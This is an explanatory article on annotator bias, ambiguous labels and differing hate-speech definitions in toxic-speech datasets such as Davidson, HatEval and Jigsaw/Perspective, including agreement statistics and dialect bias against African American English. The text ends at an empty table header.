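# Annotator bias, ambiguous labels and annotation guidelines in toxic-speech datasets

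## How a toxic-speech dataset is labelled

Toxic speech is an umbrella term for hateful, offensive, abusive or harassing language. Hate speech is a narrower category, roughly speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, though laws, platforms and researchers define it differently. Large websites receive far more posts than their moderators can read, so many use software called a classifier to flag the toxic ones. AI developers use similar software to check what their language models write. A conventional classifier learns from a dataset of thousands of posts, each with a label such as "hate speech" or "not toxic". The people who assign the labels are called annotators.

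Annotators often disagree, and even careful readers can differ on whether a post is hateful, merely rude, or a joke between friends. Some of this disagreement comes from the annotators, some from the posts and some from the instructions, and the remedy depends on the source.

### From posts to labels

One dataset serves as an example throughout. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted a classifier that could distinguish hate speech from ordinary swearing on Twitter. They started with a list of words and phrases that internet users had reported to Hatebase.org as hate speech. They searched for tweets containing those terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. From these, they randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list.

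Toxic posts are rare, so a random sample contains very few of them. When Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, looked for personal attacks in Wikipedia's discussion pages, they found that only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, or about 340. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, or about 13,000. Keyword lists are a more common way to find toxic posts. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 used them. The sample then depends on which words are listed. Hatebase's terms included "charlie" and "bird", which brought in many innocent tweets, while hateful tweets that contained no listed word were left out.

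The next step is to choose the categories. Davidson and colleagues used three: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. Of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 use only a yes-or-no label and 54 arrange their labels in a tree, usually with a yes-or-no question at the root and more specific types below it.

Annotators also need guidelines, the written definitions and rules that they are supposed to apply. Davidson and colleagues gave their coders a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it. They told the coders to consider the context in which words appeared, and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible test of clarity, but annotators can agree even when the question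 is the wrong one. For 23 of the 135 surveyed datasets, the creators report no definition.

Some researchers hire crowdworkers to label the text, and others train a small team. Davidson and colleagues hired workers through CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), a marketplace for small online tasks. Wulczyn and colleagues, who also used CrowdFlower, made each worker pass a ten-question test, mixed further test questions into the job, and removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. This removed only about the worst 2% of workers. The creators of 78 of the 135 datasets do not report who the annotators are.

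Most researchers collect several labels per post. Wulczyn and colleagues collected at least ten, and Davidson and colleagues at least three. Hugging Face's *hate speech offensive*, a public copy of the Davidson data, lists the number of votes for each category, with up to nine votes for some tweets. Davidson and colleagues used the majority vote as the gold label, the one treated as correct, and dropped tweets that had no majority.

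Their paper reports 24,802 labelled tweets, but the version that later researchers use has 24,783. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) breaks these down into 1,430 "hate speech", 19,190 "offensive" and 4,163 neither. Fewer than 6% were labelled "hate speech", although every tweet contained a term that somebody had reported as hate speech.

### The same labels teach the model and grade it

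After annotators label the posts, researchers split them into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to test the model on posts it has not seen. Both sets are produced with the same keywords, guidelines and annotators, so the test measures how well the model reproduces the labels, not whether the labels are right.

A high overall score can hide poor performance on one class. Davidson's best model had an average precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Fewer than half of the tweets it classified as hate speech had that label, and it missed almost 40% of the tweets that did. The average was high because the model did better on the "offensive" class, which was much larger.

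Biased labels are harder to spot. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson data and compared its results on tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans though not limited to them, and on tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Accuracy was higher on the AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. But among tweets that annotators had *not* labelled "offensive", the classifier called 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the others. Both results can be true only if annotators had labelled at least seven in eight of the AAE tweets "offensive", so a classifier that gave nearly every AAE tweet that label would nearly always agree with them. The 46.3% may well be too low, because the test counted the classifier as correct when it repeated an annotator's mistake of labelling a harmless AAE tweet "offensive".

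### Perspective, the toxicity scorer

The most influential product of this process is Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of the conversation, and lists separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that the service had over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day at its peak.

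Perspective grew out of the same collaboration with Wikipedia's parent foundation that produced the personal-attacks data. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the first model was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. Its score reflected how similar a new comment was to those people had called toxic, not how vicious it was. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that first learned the patterns of written language by filling in missing stretches of text, partly from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It was then trained on 38 million records with human toxicity labels, in 18 languages but mostly English.

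Perspective also shows that a dataset can be flawed even when every label is correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the model did well on its test set and that the team had audited the human labels, but users still found that it flagged harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. A second audit found that most of the training comments with such words really were toxic and too few were harmless, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. The fault lay in the sampling, so better guidelines would not have prevented it.

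Researchers came to use Perspective as a measuring instrument. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Some of that work used Perspective's scores as training labels and then used Perspective to evaluate the resulting models, so a model that had learned its errors scored well for repeating them. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving the versions numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure Perspective's over-flagging of AAE but cannot establish whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it.

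Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help to users who need to move elsewhere. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later researchers will still have something to compare against.

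### Measuring agreement

There is no independent record of which posts are toxic, so researchers usually judge labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same post the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of posts on which they match, but annotators can match by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each labelled 95 out of 100 posts "not toxic" without reading any of them would agree on about 90% of the posts.

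Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. For example, two annotators might label 100 posts and agree that 10 are toxic and 76 are not. They disagree on the other 14, with each annotator labelling seven of them toxic. Raw agreement is 86%. Each annotator has labelled 17 posts toxic and 83 not toxic, so by chance they would both say toxic 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of the time and both say not toxic 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time, which adds up to about 72%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.50.

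Now suppose the posts are evenly mixed. Both annotators call 43 toxic and 43 harmless, and they disagree on the same 14. Raw agreement is still 86%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.72.

| 100 posts | Both "toxic" | Both "not toxic" | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few toxic | 10 | 76 | 14 | 86% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Evenly mixed | 43 | 43 | 14 | 86% | 50% | 0.72 |

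The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider than that. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on "yes", but had a kappa of just 0.18. Balancing the yes and no answers raised kappa to 0.77 with the same number of agreements. Kappa is zero whenever one annotator gives the same answer to everything, however often the other agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that collects reports of AI harms from social media, got a kappa of 0.000 on some of its checks for this reason, even though its two annotators agreed strongly overall.

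Kappas from datasets with different shares of toxic posts are not directly comparable, and the share of toxic posts depends heavily on how the researchers sampled. Suppose two annotators of Wikipedia comments each catch 80% of personal attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments, independently of one another. On the random sample, with 0.9% attacks, they would agree 90% of the time and get a kappa of 0.09. On the comments from blocked users, with 16.9% attacks, they would agree 87% of the time and get a kappa of 0.54. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so the lower kappa doesn't mean they are worse at the task. It does reflect a real problem with the labels, because when attacks are that rare, most of the comments these annotators flag would be false alarms.

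Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa does so for any fixed number of answers per post. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It also works when different people label different posts and some answers are missing, as happens with crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues report an alpha of 0.45. That is "moderate" on widely copied scales, but the cut-offs are matters of opinion and don't account for the mix of posts. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) recommends that researchers also report confidence intervals and look at the pattern of disagreements.

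Davidson and colleagues report no kappa, only an agreement of 92% that CrowdFlower calculated for them. Their other numbers allow a rough check. The coders were unanimous on about 66% of the tweets. If every tweet had exactly three coders and the rest split two to one, two coders picked at random would agree about 77% of the time, and kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.5. The 92% looks closer to the average share of coders who chose the winning label, which is much higher than pairwise agreement, at about 89% on the same assumptions.

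### Where disagreement comes from

An agreement score measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. One cause of disagreement is an unclear category. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators accepted either condition alone. A rude comment that is unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition, and two careful annotators could label it differently if they had different versions in mind.

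A post can be ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is defensible, even when the category is clear enough. One tweet in the Davidson data applies a common insult to curiosity, and the researchers suspect that coders who marked it as hate speech took "Curiosity" for a person. Missing context makes many more posts ambiguous. A line that reads as an attack may be a rap lyric or a joke between friends, and an annotator who sees only the line has to guess.

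Annotators also bring different beliefs, backgrounds and knowledge to the same words. Annotator bias arises when these differences push the labels in a consistent direction. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their coders tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, although the definition they had been given covered insults to any targeted group. Agreement scores do little to reveal such bias, because when most coders share it, they agree with one another and the score rises.

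Some wrong labels are careless mistakes. A tweet in the same dataset asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name Redskins. Most of its coders labelled it as hate speech, most likely because they skimmed it and noticed the slur. The model classified the tweet as "offensive", which was arguably closer to correct but was counted as an error.

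## What the categories mean in different datasets

Research teams write or borrow different definitions of hate speech, so the same post can be labeled hateful in one dataset and harmless in another even if no annotator made a mistake.

### One post under five definitions

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collects the definitions used in six English-language datasets. Five of them show how much the definitions can differ.

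Waseem and Hovy published the earliest of these datasets in 2016, a collection of 16,914 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Their guidelines count a tweet as hate speech if it meets any one of eleven criteria. These include using a racist or sexist slur, attacking a minority, negatively stereotyping one, criticising one without a well-founded argument, and supporting certain hashtags, such as #BanIslam. The eleventh covers ambiguous tweets on these topics posted under offensive screen names.

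The Davidson definition of hate speech covers language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to insult, humiliate or demean the group's members.

HatEval, a collection of tweets for a 2019 research contest, covers only hate against immigrants and women. Its guidelines give a general definition, then list what counts. For immigrants, the list includes insults, threats and references to them as competitors for government resources. Annotators also decided whether each tweet was "aggressive", and one sign of aggression was frustration at privileges a government supposedly gives the group.

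TRAC, a set of 12,000 Facebook messages, has labels for aggression against anyone, whether or not they belong to a particular group. Aggression is "overt" if the words or grammar show it openly. Otherwise it is "covert", which often means sarcasm or insincere politeness.

The last of the five is Jigsaw's collection of 159,571 Wikipedia comments, released for a contest on the website Kaggle. The contest instructions list six labels ("toxic", "severe toxic", "obscene", "threat", "insult" and "identity hate") without defining them. Fortuna and colleagues assumed that Perspective's definitions applied, since the same team made Perspective and the dataset. Under those definitions, a toxic comment is a rude one that is likely to drive people away, and an identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity.

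An invented example is the post "How lovely that immigrants get public housing first. My mum has only waited six years." It contains no slur, swear word or threat.

| Dataset | What decides the case | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Criticises a minority without a well-founded argument | "racism" |
| Davidson | No clear hatred or intent to insult, no offensive word | "neither" |
| HatEval | Immigrants as rivals for government resources, resentment of their supposed privileges | hate speech, and "aggressive" |
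| TRAC | Indirect attack in polite words | "covert aggression" |
| Jigsaw Wikipedia | Unlikely to drive anyone away, but negative about a group | not "toxic", perhaps "identity hate" |

An annotator could dispute some of these labels, but they would still differ between definitions. Fortuna and colleagues prefer the explicit lists of Waseem and Hovy and of HatEval to Davidson's vaguer wording. A list probably helps the annotators of one dataset agree with each other, but it doesn't make two datasets agree. Long lists also tend to cover more posts. The invented post, for example, is hateful under the two most explicit definitions and harmless under the vague one.

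### Fortuna's comparison of six datasets

Fortuna and colleagues then used a program called FastText to test whether categories with similar names contain similar posts. Their sixth dataset was 4,000 tweets labeled for misogyny, from a 2018 contest called Evalita. FastText represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. The team averaged the words' numbers to get a point for each message, then averaged the messages' points to get one for each category. Categories whose posts use similar language end up close together.

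Some categories were close to others with similar names. Davidson's "hate speech" was close to Jigsaw's "identity hate" and HatEval's hate speech, but farther from Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to Jigsaw's "toxic" than to Evalita's misogyny, even though Fortuna and colleagues had found no clear distinction between sexism and misogyny in the literature. Jigsaw's "toxic" and TRAC's aggression were far apart, although both are umbrella terms. Within the Jigsaw data, "severe toxic" was far from "toxic", although the names suggest only a difference of degree.

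These distances are weaker evidence about definitions than they may seem, because averaged words mostly reflect topic and platform. Wikipedia editors quarrelling over an article use different language from Facebook users arguing about politics, so their posts would still be some distance apart if one team had labelled them all under one definition.

The second experiment tested Perspective on every dataset using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For hate speech, F1 was higher on the Davidson data than on HatEval, and higher on HatEval than on the data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. For the umbrella categories, Perspective again did better on the Davidson data than on the Jigsaw data, and did worst on TRAC, especially on covert aggression.

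F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets because, like kappa, they depend on the share of toxic posts. About 83% of the Davidson tweets are hateful or offensive, while only 10% of the Jigsaw comments have any of the six labels. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both datasets. Its F1 would be 0.88 on the Davidson data and 0.60 on the Jigsaw data, because a larger share of the posts it flags in Jigsaw would be harmless. A gap of that size can therefore appear even if both datasets define toxicity the same way.

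Fortuna and colleagues concluded that researchers used many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which made most of the public datasets incompatible. The conclusion seems right, though the definitions support it better than the two experiments do.

They also found that the Jigsaw labels don't always follow the annotation instructions, which treat the other five labels as subtypes of "toxic". Every comment with one of those labels should therefore also be labelled "toxic", but 317 comments labelled "obscene" were not, nor were 301 labelled "insult", 54 labelled "identity hate" and 22 labelled "threat". These are few compared with the roughly 16,000 comments that have at least one label, but merging the annotators' votes can't easily explain them. If everyone who ticked "obscene" had also ticked "toxic", then "toxic" would always have had at least as many votes. Some annotators must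 have seen obscenity they did not consider toxic, perhaps friendly swearing, and followed their own judgement instead of the instructions.

### Which parts of a definition vary

Most definitions of hate speech share a core. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions into 14 elements and found four that appear in almost all the definitions: a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic of the target's group, such as its religion. A post without that link is merely offensive. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of datasets in 14 languages, also finds that most of the datasets define hate speech in broadly the same way, as language that attacks people over protected parts of their identity.

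Annotators have trouble applying that core to a post. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) gathered 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, Wikipedia, dictionaries and research papers, and sorted the components of each by whether they described the target, the speaker's intent or the act. Three annotators coded the definitions, with an average kappa of 0.64. The totals need careful reading because 278 of the definitions are platform policies, which are the same few texts in many translations. The coders also went by word roots, so "harm" and "hurt" count as different components, and some of the variation is only in wording.

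Definitions of hate speech also differ in which groups they protect, and this can change how a text is labelled. Religion, race, ethnicity and nationality are the most commonly listed characteristics, while age appears less often. Korre and colleagues give the example of an insult that applies a homophobic slur to "collectivists". It is hate speech under a definition that covers sexual orientation and political opinion, but not under one that omits both. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) compared the rules of five social media companies and found that most protect at least one group that the others leave out. Few of the rules mention veterans or people with serious diseases, for example.

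Researchers often borrow a definition without checking whether it fits. Of 30 research papers that Korre and colleagues examined, 17 took theirs from another paper, a law or a platform. One dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets uses a definition from an encyclopedia of the American constitution, which covers gender and sexual orientation. Syria's legislation mentions only race, and Jordan's only race, religion and ethnicity. A broader definition may well be better for research, but labels based on it don't show what the law prohibits where people speak the dialect.

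Davidson's definition includes language that the speaker means as an insult, but annotators can't observe intent and have to guess it from a single tweet. Jigsaw avoids this by defining toxicity by a comment's likely effect on the reader. The label then depends on which reader the annotator imagines, because a comment that drives one person out of a discussion may amuse another.

Datasets differ in how broadly they define hate speech. Davidson and colleagues chose not to limit it to threats and incitement to violence, as many criminal laws roughly do, because that would have excluded much of what they considered hate speech. Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, a slur is enough for a tweet to qualify, while the Davidson coders could label the same tweet "offensive" or even "neither".

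Definitions also differ on whether repeating hateful words without endorsing them counts as hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares four English datasets on this point. One excludes posts that report or reject hate, and another exempts quoted lyrics and words used within a group. A third treats replies to hate speech and reclaimed slurs as harmless, and the fourth has no stated rule.

Instead of a single definition of hate speech, *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles et al., 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone or merely quotes someone else. A language model answers each question separately. A small decision tree, a chain of simple rules, then learns from a dataset's labels which combinations of answers count as hate in that dataset. The questions stay the same across datasets, and only the rules change. Conventional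 classifiers were usually more accurate on the dataset they had learned from, but the checklist's performance held up better on others.

### Relabelling the same posts

*Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the effect of a definition by keeping the posts the same and changing the definition. It used 1,000 posts from the Davidson, TRAC and Jigsaw data, divided into batches of 200, each half harmful and half harmless according to the original labels. American crowd workers judged them under one of five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hate speech, or a catch-all covering any of the four. The instructions always gave the same examples, so only the term and its definition changed.

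Agreement was low throughout. It varied least between batches for the two broadest categories, toxicity and the catch-all, but alpha stayed below 0.5 for both. Workers judged posts from the hate speech part of the Davidson data more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech.

To measure how much the new labels differed from the originals, Korre and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against both sets. A classifier trained on the Jigsaw data matched 85% of the new labels on Jigsaw comments when workers had used the toxicity definition, but only 61% when they had used the hate speech definition, as expected if definitions matter. A classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels matched 82% of the original labels on tweets from the same source, but only 64% of the new labels when workers had used Davidson's own definition of hate speech. Each batch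 had only 50 posts per source, but an 18-point drop is hard to attribute to chance alone. The original labels evidently also depended on who applied the written definition and how they understood it.

Legal definitions change the labels much more. Luo and colleagues asked ten law students to judge 488 posts against eleven definitions: two offences in Canada's criminal code, four Canadian human rights codes and the rules of five platforms. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided. Only 22 posts (4.5%) violated any of the eleven, and another 28 were "unclear". Most of the posts were comments from news sites, which had toxicity scores but no hate speech label. The other 70 came from four datasets that allow a direct comparison.

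| Source | Posts | Hate speech under the original labels | Violates at least one legal or platform definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| SBIC (Twitter and Gab) | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Implicit Hate Speech (Twitter) | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext (Reddit) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| All four | 70 | 33 | 12 |

The share of positives fell from 47% to 17%. The two datasets that dropped to zero concentrate on indirect or subtle hostility. One of their posts complained about lending money to someone "who can be deported at will", which the law students regarded as discrimination but not hate speech. The HateXplain count rose by two out of 20 posts, so legal labels are not always stricter, though such a small change means little. A post counted as positive if it met any one of the eleven definitions, most of which come from human rights codes and platform rules that are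 broader than the criminal code, so the 17% is not the share that would be criminal.

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law whether each of 100 tweets that HatEval's annotators had labelled as hateful was open to prosecution in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. All three said yes for only 4 tweets under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under British law. At least two said yes for 20, 25 and 19 respectively. Some of the differences come from the statutes. For instance, the Italian law used in the study does not cover gender, so most of the tweets about women fall outside its scope.

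The law did not offer a firmer standard than a researcher's definition. The experts' average kappa was 0.19 under Greek law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under British law. The main criterion was whether a tweet incited violence, which is hard to judge from a tweet on its own. One tweet called for deporting "them all" and added a hashtag about building the border wall. Two experts saw no necessary racial motive, while the third considered the political climate at the time and would have prosecuted. Each expert took about ten hours to label 100 tweets under the three laws.

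How a doubtful case should be labelled may depend on how the label will be used. In 2026, the German research contest GermEval included a task on defamation law that allowed only true or false, with no "undecided" option. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper about one entry, calls it defensible to count doubtful steps as "punishable" if the system only selects posts for human review. This would be much harder to defend if the system issued penalties.

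### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A model trained on HatEval may learn that complaints about immigrants and public housing are hateful. If it is then tested on the Davidson data, labeling such complaints hateful counts as an error. Combining the two datasets for training gives the model similar posts with opposite labels.

The "harmless" class also causes problems. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, point out that the annotators of misogyny datasets looked only for misogyny. A racist tweet that isn't misogynous is therefore a negative example in these datasets, and a model trained on a mixture of datasets may learn not to flag such tweets.

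Researchers usually get around mismatched labels by reducing them to "hate" and "not hate", but they do this in different ways. HateXplain labels posts as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts the "offensive" posts as hate, *To Jev or Not?* counts them as not hate, and *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) leaves them out. These three papers, all from 2026, can thus report results on "HateXplain" for three different tasks.

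Shubeli and colleagues also provide recent figures on how badly models transfer between datasets. They trained BERT, a small 2018 language model that is still a common basis for classifiers, on one of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval or HateXplain) and tested it on another. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the six pairings, the average AUC was 0.672 and the highest was 0.704.

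Llama 3, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.874 when simply asked whether each post was hateful. Its training data may have included these public datasets. But OLMo, a similar model whose training data is open to inspection, reached 0.870 on a different dataset after the researchers removed posts that matched OLMo's training data. Labels from the target dataset helped further. The best versions of BERT averaged 0.914 with 2,000 of them plus Llama's own labels.

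Llama's mistakes suggest where the definitions differ. When it was at least 85% confident, its answer contradicted the human label for 7% of the Davidson tweets, 24% of the HatEval tweets and 35% of the HateXplain posts. On HateXplain, 99% of these were posts that Llama labeled hateful and the dataset did not. Random errors would go in both directions, so this pattern more likely reflects a different threshold for hate. The researchers partly set that threshold themselves by counting posts without a majority label as not hate.

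The low figure for the Davidson data is also partly due to their choices. They counted an "offensive" tweet as hate if at least one coder had called it hate speech, and discarded the other offensive tweets. Nearly 70% of their "hate" examples were tweets that most coders had called merely offensive, and the harmless examples all came from the "neither" class. Separating these two groups is much easier than making the distinction Davidson and colleagues set out to make.

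The problem persists in newer models. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which trains large language models on several hate speech datasets, finds that performance can suffer on a dataset not used in training, and names differing guidelines as a possible cause. Putting each dataset's guidelines in the prompt might help, but if the wording never varies, the model may simply learn to recognise the dataset by it.

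### Is it the definitions or the posts?

A model could fail to transfer between HatEval and the Davidson dataset because its training data lacked the relevant vocabulary, even if both teams had used the same definition. HatEval is about immigrants and women, while the Davidson tweets all contain terms from a list of reported slurs and phrases.

The topic of the training data clearly matters a great deal. Bourgeade and colleagues separated their datasets by topic and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. T5, another small language model, scored 83 on the Evalita misogyny tweets after training on datasets about gender. After training on datasets about race and immigration, it scored 36, about what it would have got by calling every tweet harmless. The 83 is somewhat inflated, because the gender training data included tweets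 from HatEval, and most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the same collections as the Evalita contest.

Transfer was much better when neither dataset was limited to one topic. Bourgeade and colleagues paired the Davidson data with a large Twitter dataset by Founta and others. T5's score on the Davidson data fell from 93 to 83 when it trained on the Founta data instead, and its score on the Founta data fell from 81 to 73 when it trained on the Davidson data. However, the researchers had already removed the "offensive" and "abusive" tweets, over which the two definitions are most likely to conflict.

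HatEval is the best evidence for the objection, because a model can fail on it even when trained and tested on the same dataset. T5 scored only 39 on HatEval's test tweets about immigrants after training on HatEval's own training tweets, which have the same written definition. It scored 65 on those test tweets after training on the Founta data. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in the kinds of tweets in HatEval's training and test sets. Shubeli and colleagues note that tweets with certain hashtags or terms were also more likely to have a hate label in one set than in the other.

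A model trained on one dataset can still do poorly on another that covers the same topic. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained a model on a sexism dataset and got a macro F1 of 87 on its own test set, but only 52 on another dataset that also deals largely with sexism. The drop can't be attributed to differing definitions alone, because many of the tweets in the first dataset came from searches for the phrase "call me sexist, but".

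Only the relabelling experiments kept the posts the same, and the labels still changed. Sampling and topic probably account for much of the drop between datasets, though nobody has measured exactly how much. But differences in the posts and differences in the category definitions need different remedies. More varied posts can help a model learn new vocabulary, but they can't settle whether the complaint about public housing is hate speech if two datasets label it in opposite ways.

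That may be why pooling datasets helps despite the conflicts. Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets and compared models trained on the whole collection with models trained on one dataset. For BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on tweets, the average macro F1 across 12 test sets was 70.1 with all the data and 58.3 with the best single dataset. Size was not the only reason, since a pooled sample of about 5,300 tweets, no larger than the single dataset, still reached 68.6. Three other language models also scored about 3 to 4 points higher with pooled samples of equal size.

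The comparison favoured pooling in two ways. The smaller pooled samples contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the single datasets. The pooled models had also trained on tweets from every dataset in the test, so they could learn each one's patterns. Antypas and Camacho-Collados therefore had an expert label a fresh set of tweets. On these too, training on the balanced pooled samples beat training on the best single datasets, by at least 10 points for all four language models. The fresh set contained only 20 hateful tweets, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

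Pooling did not help on every test set. On HatEval's, BERTweet scored 57.1 after training on all the datasets and 65.5 after training only on Measuring Hate Speech, a broad collection. A pooled model learns roughly an average of its sources' definitions, which works for posts that nearly everyone would call hateful. For other posts, a platform with its own rules still needs test posts that people have labelled under those rules.

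## Missing context: dialect, reclaimed slurs and conversation

Even with a clear definition, annotators can't label some posts because the deciding fact isn't in the post. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile but is harmless as an answer to someone who has just asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Context can also make a post worse. In one Wikipedia discussion, "Great argument!" reads as a compliment until one sees the previous comment, which called another editor "inherently stupid".

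Most annotators see only the post, so they don't know who wrote it, whether the writer and the reader are friends, or what the last person said. They may not recognise the dialect either. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked how well they understood English.

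### Dialect and the "offensive" label

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues ran both sentences through Perspective, which gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. They then checked whether the human labels in the Davidson and Founta datasets showed the same tendency to treat the dialect as more toxic.

Neither dataset records the tweeters' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used an existing model trained on 60 million American tweets with known locations, combined with census figures on race and ethnicity. The model gives the probability that each tweet is written in African American English (AAE).

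Tweets with a higher estimated probability of being in African American English were more likely to have a toxic label. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.355 for "abusive" in the Founta data. It was much weaker for the most serious categories, at 0.14 for Founta's "hateful" and −0.06 for Davidson's "hate speech".

A single common word could produce such a correlation. To check, Sap and colleagues took each word in the vocabulary in turn, removed all tweets that contained it, and recalculated the correlations. Nearly all of them persisted. The exception was the correlation for the "hateful" label in Founta's dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", a form many African Americans use casually.

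Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. As described earlier, the one trained on the Davidson data wrongly flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive". The one trained on the Founta data wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the others. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

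All these results rely on the dialect model, which might treat swearing as a sign of AAE, so Sap and colleagues also ran the Davidson classifier on tweets by survey participants who had reported their race. On average, it gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, and tweets by white participants 13.5%. When they used the dialect model to divide another large collection, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. If the classifier reacts to dialect, the gap should be smaller by race than by dialect, since many African Americans don't tweet in AAE.

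### Five datasets, one direction

Thomas Davidson, who led the work on the 2017 dataset, tested it again with Bhattacharya and Weber, along with four other datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the same dialect model strongly associated with either Black or white Americans. The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier put in a toxic class.

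| Training data | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
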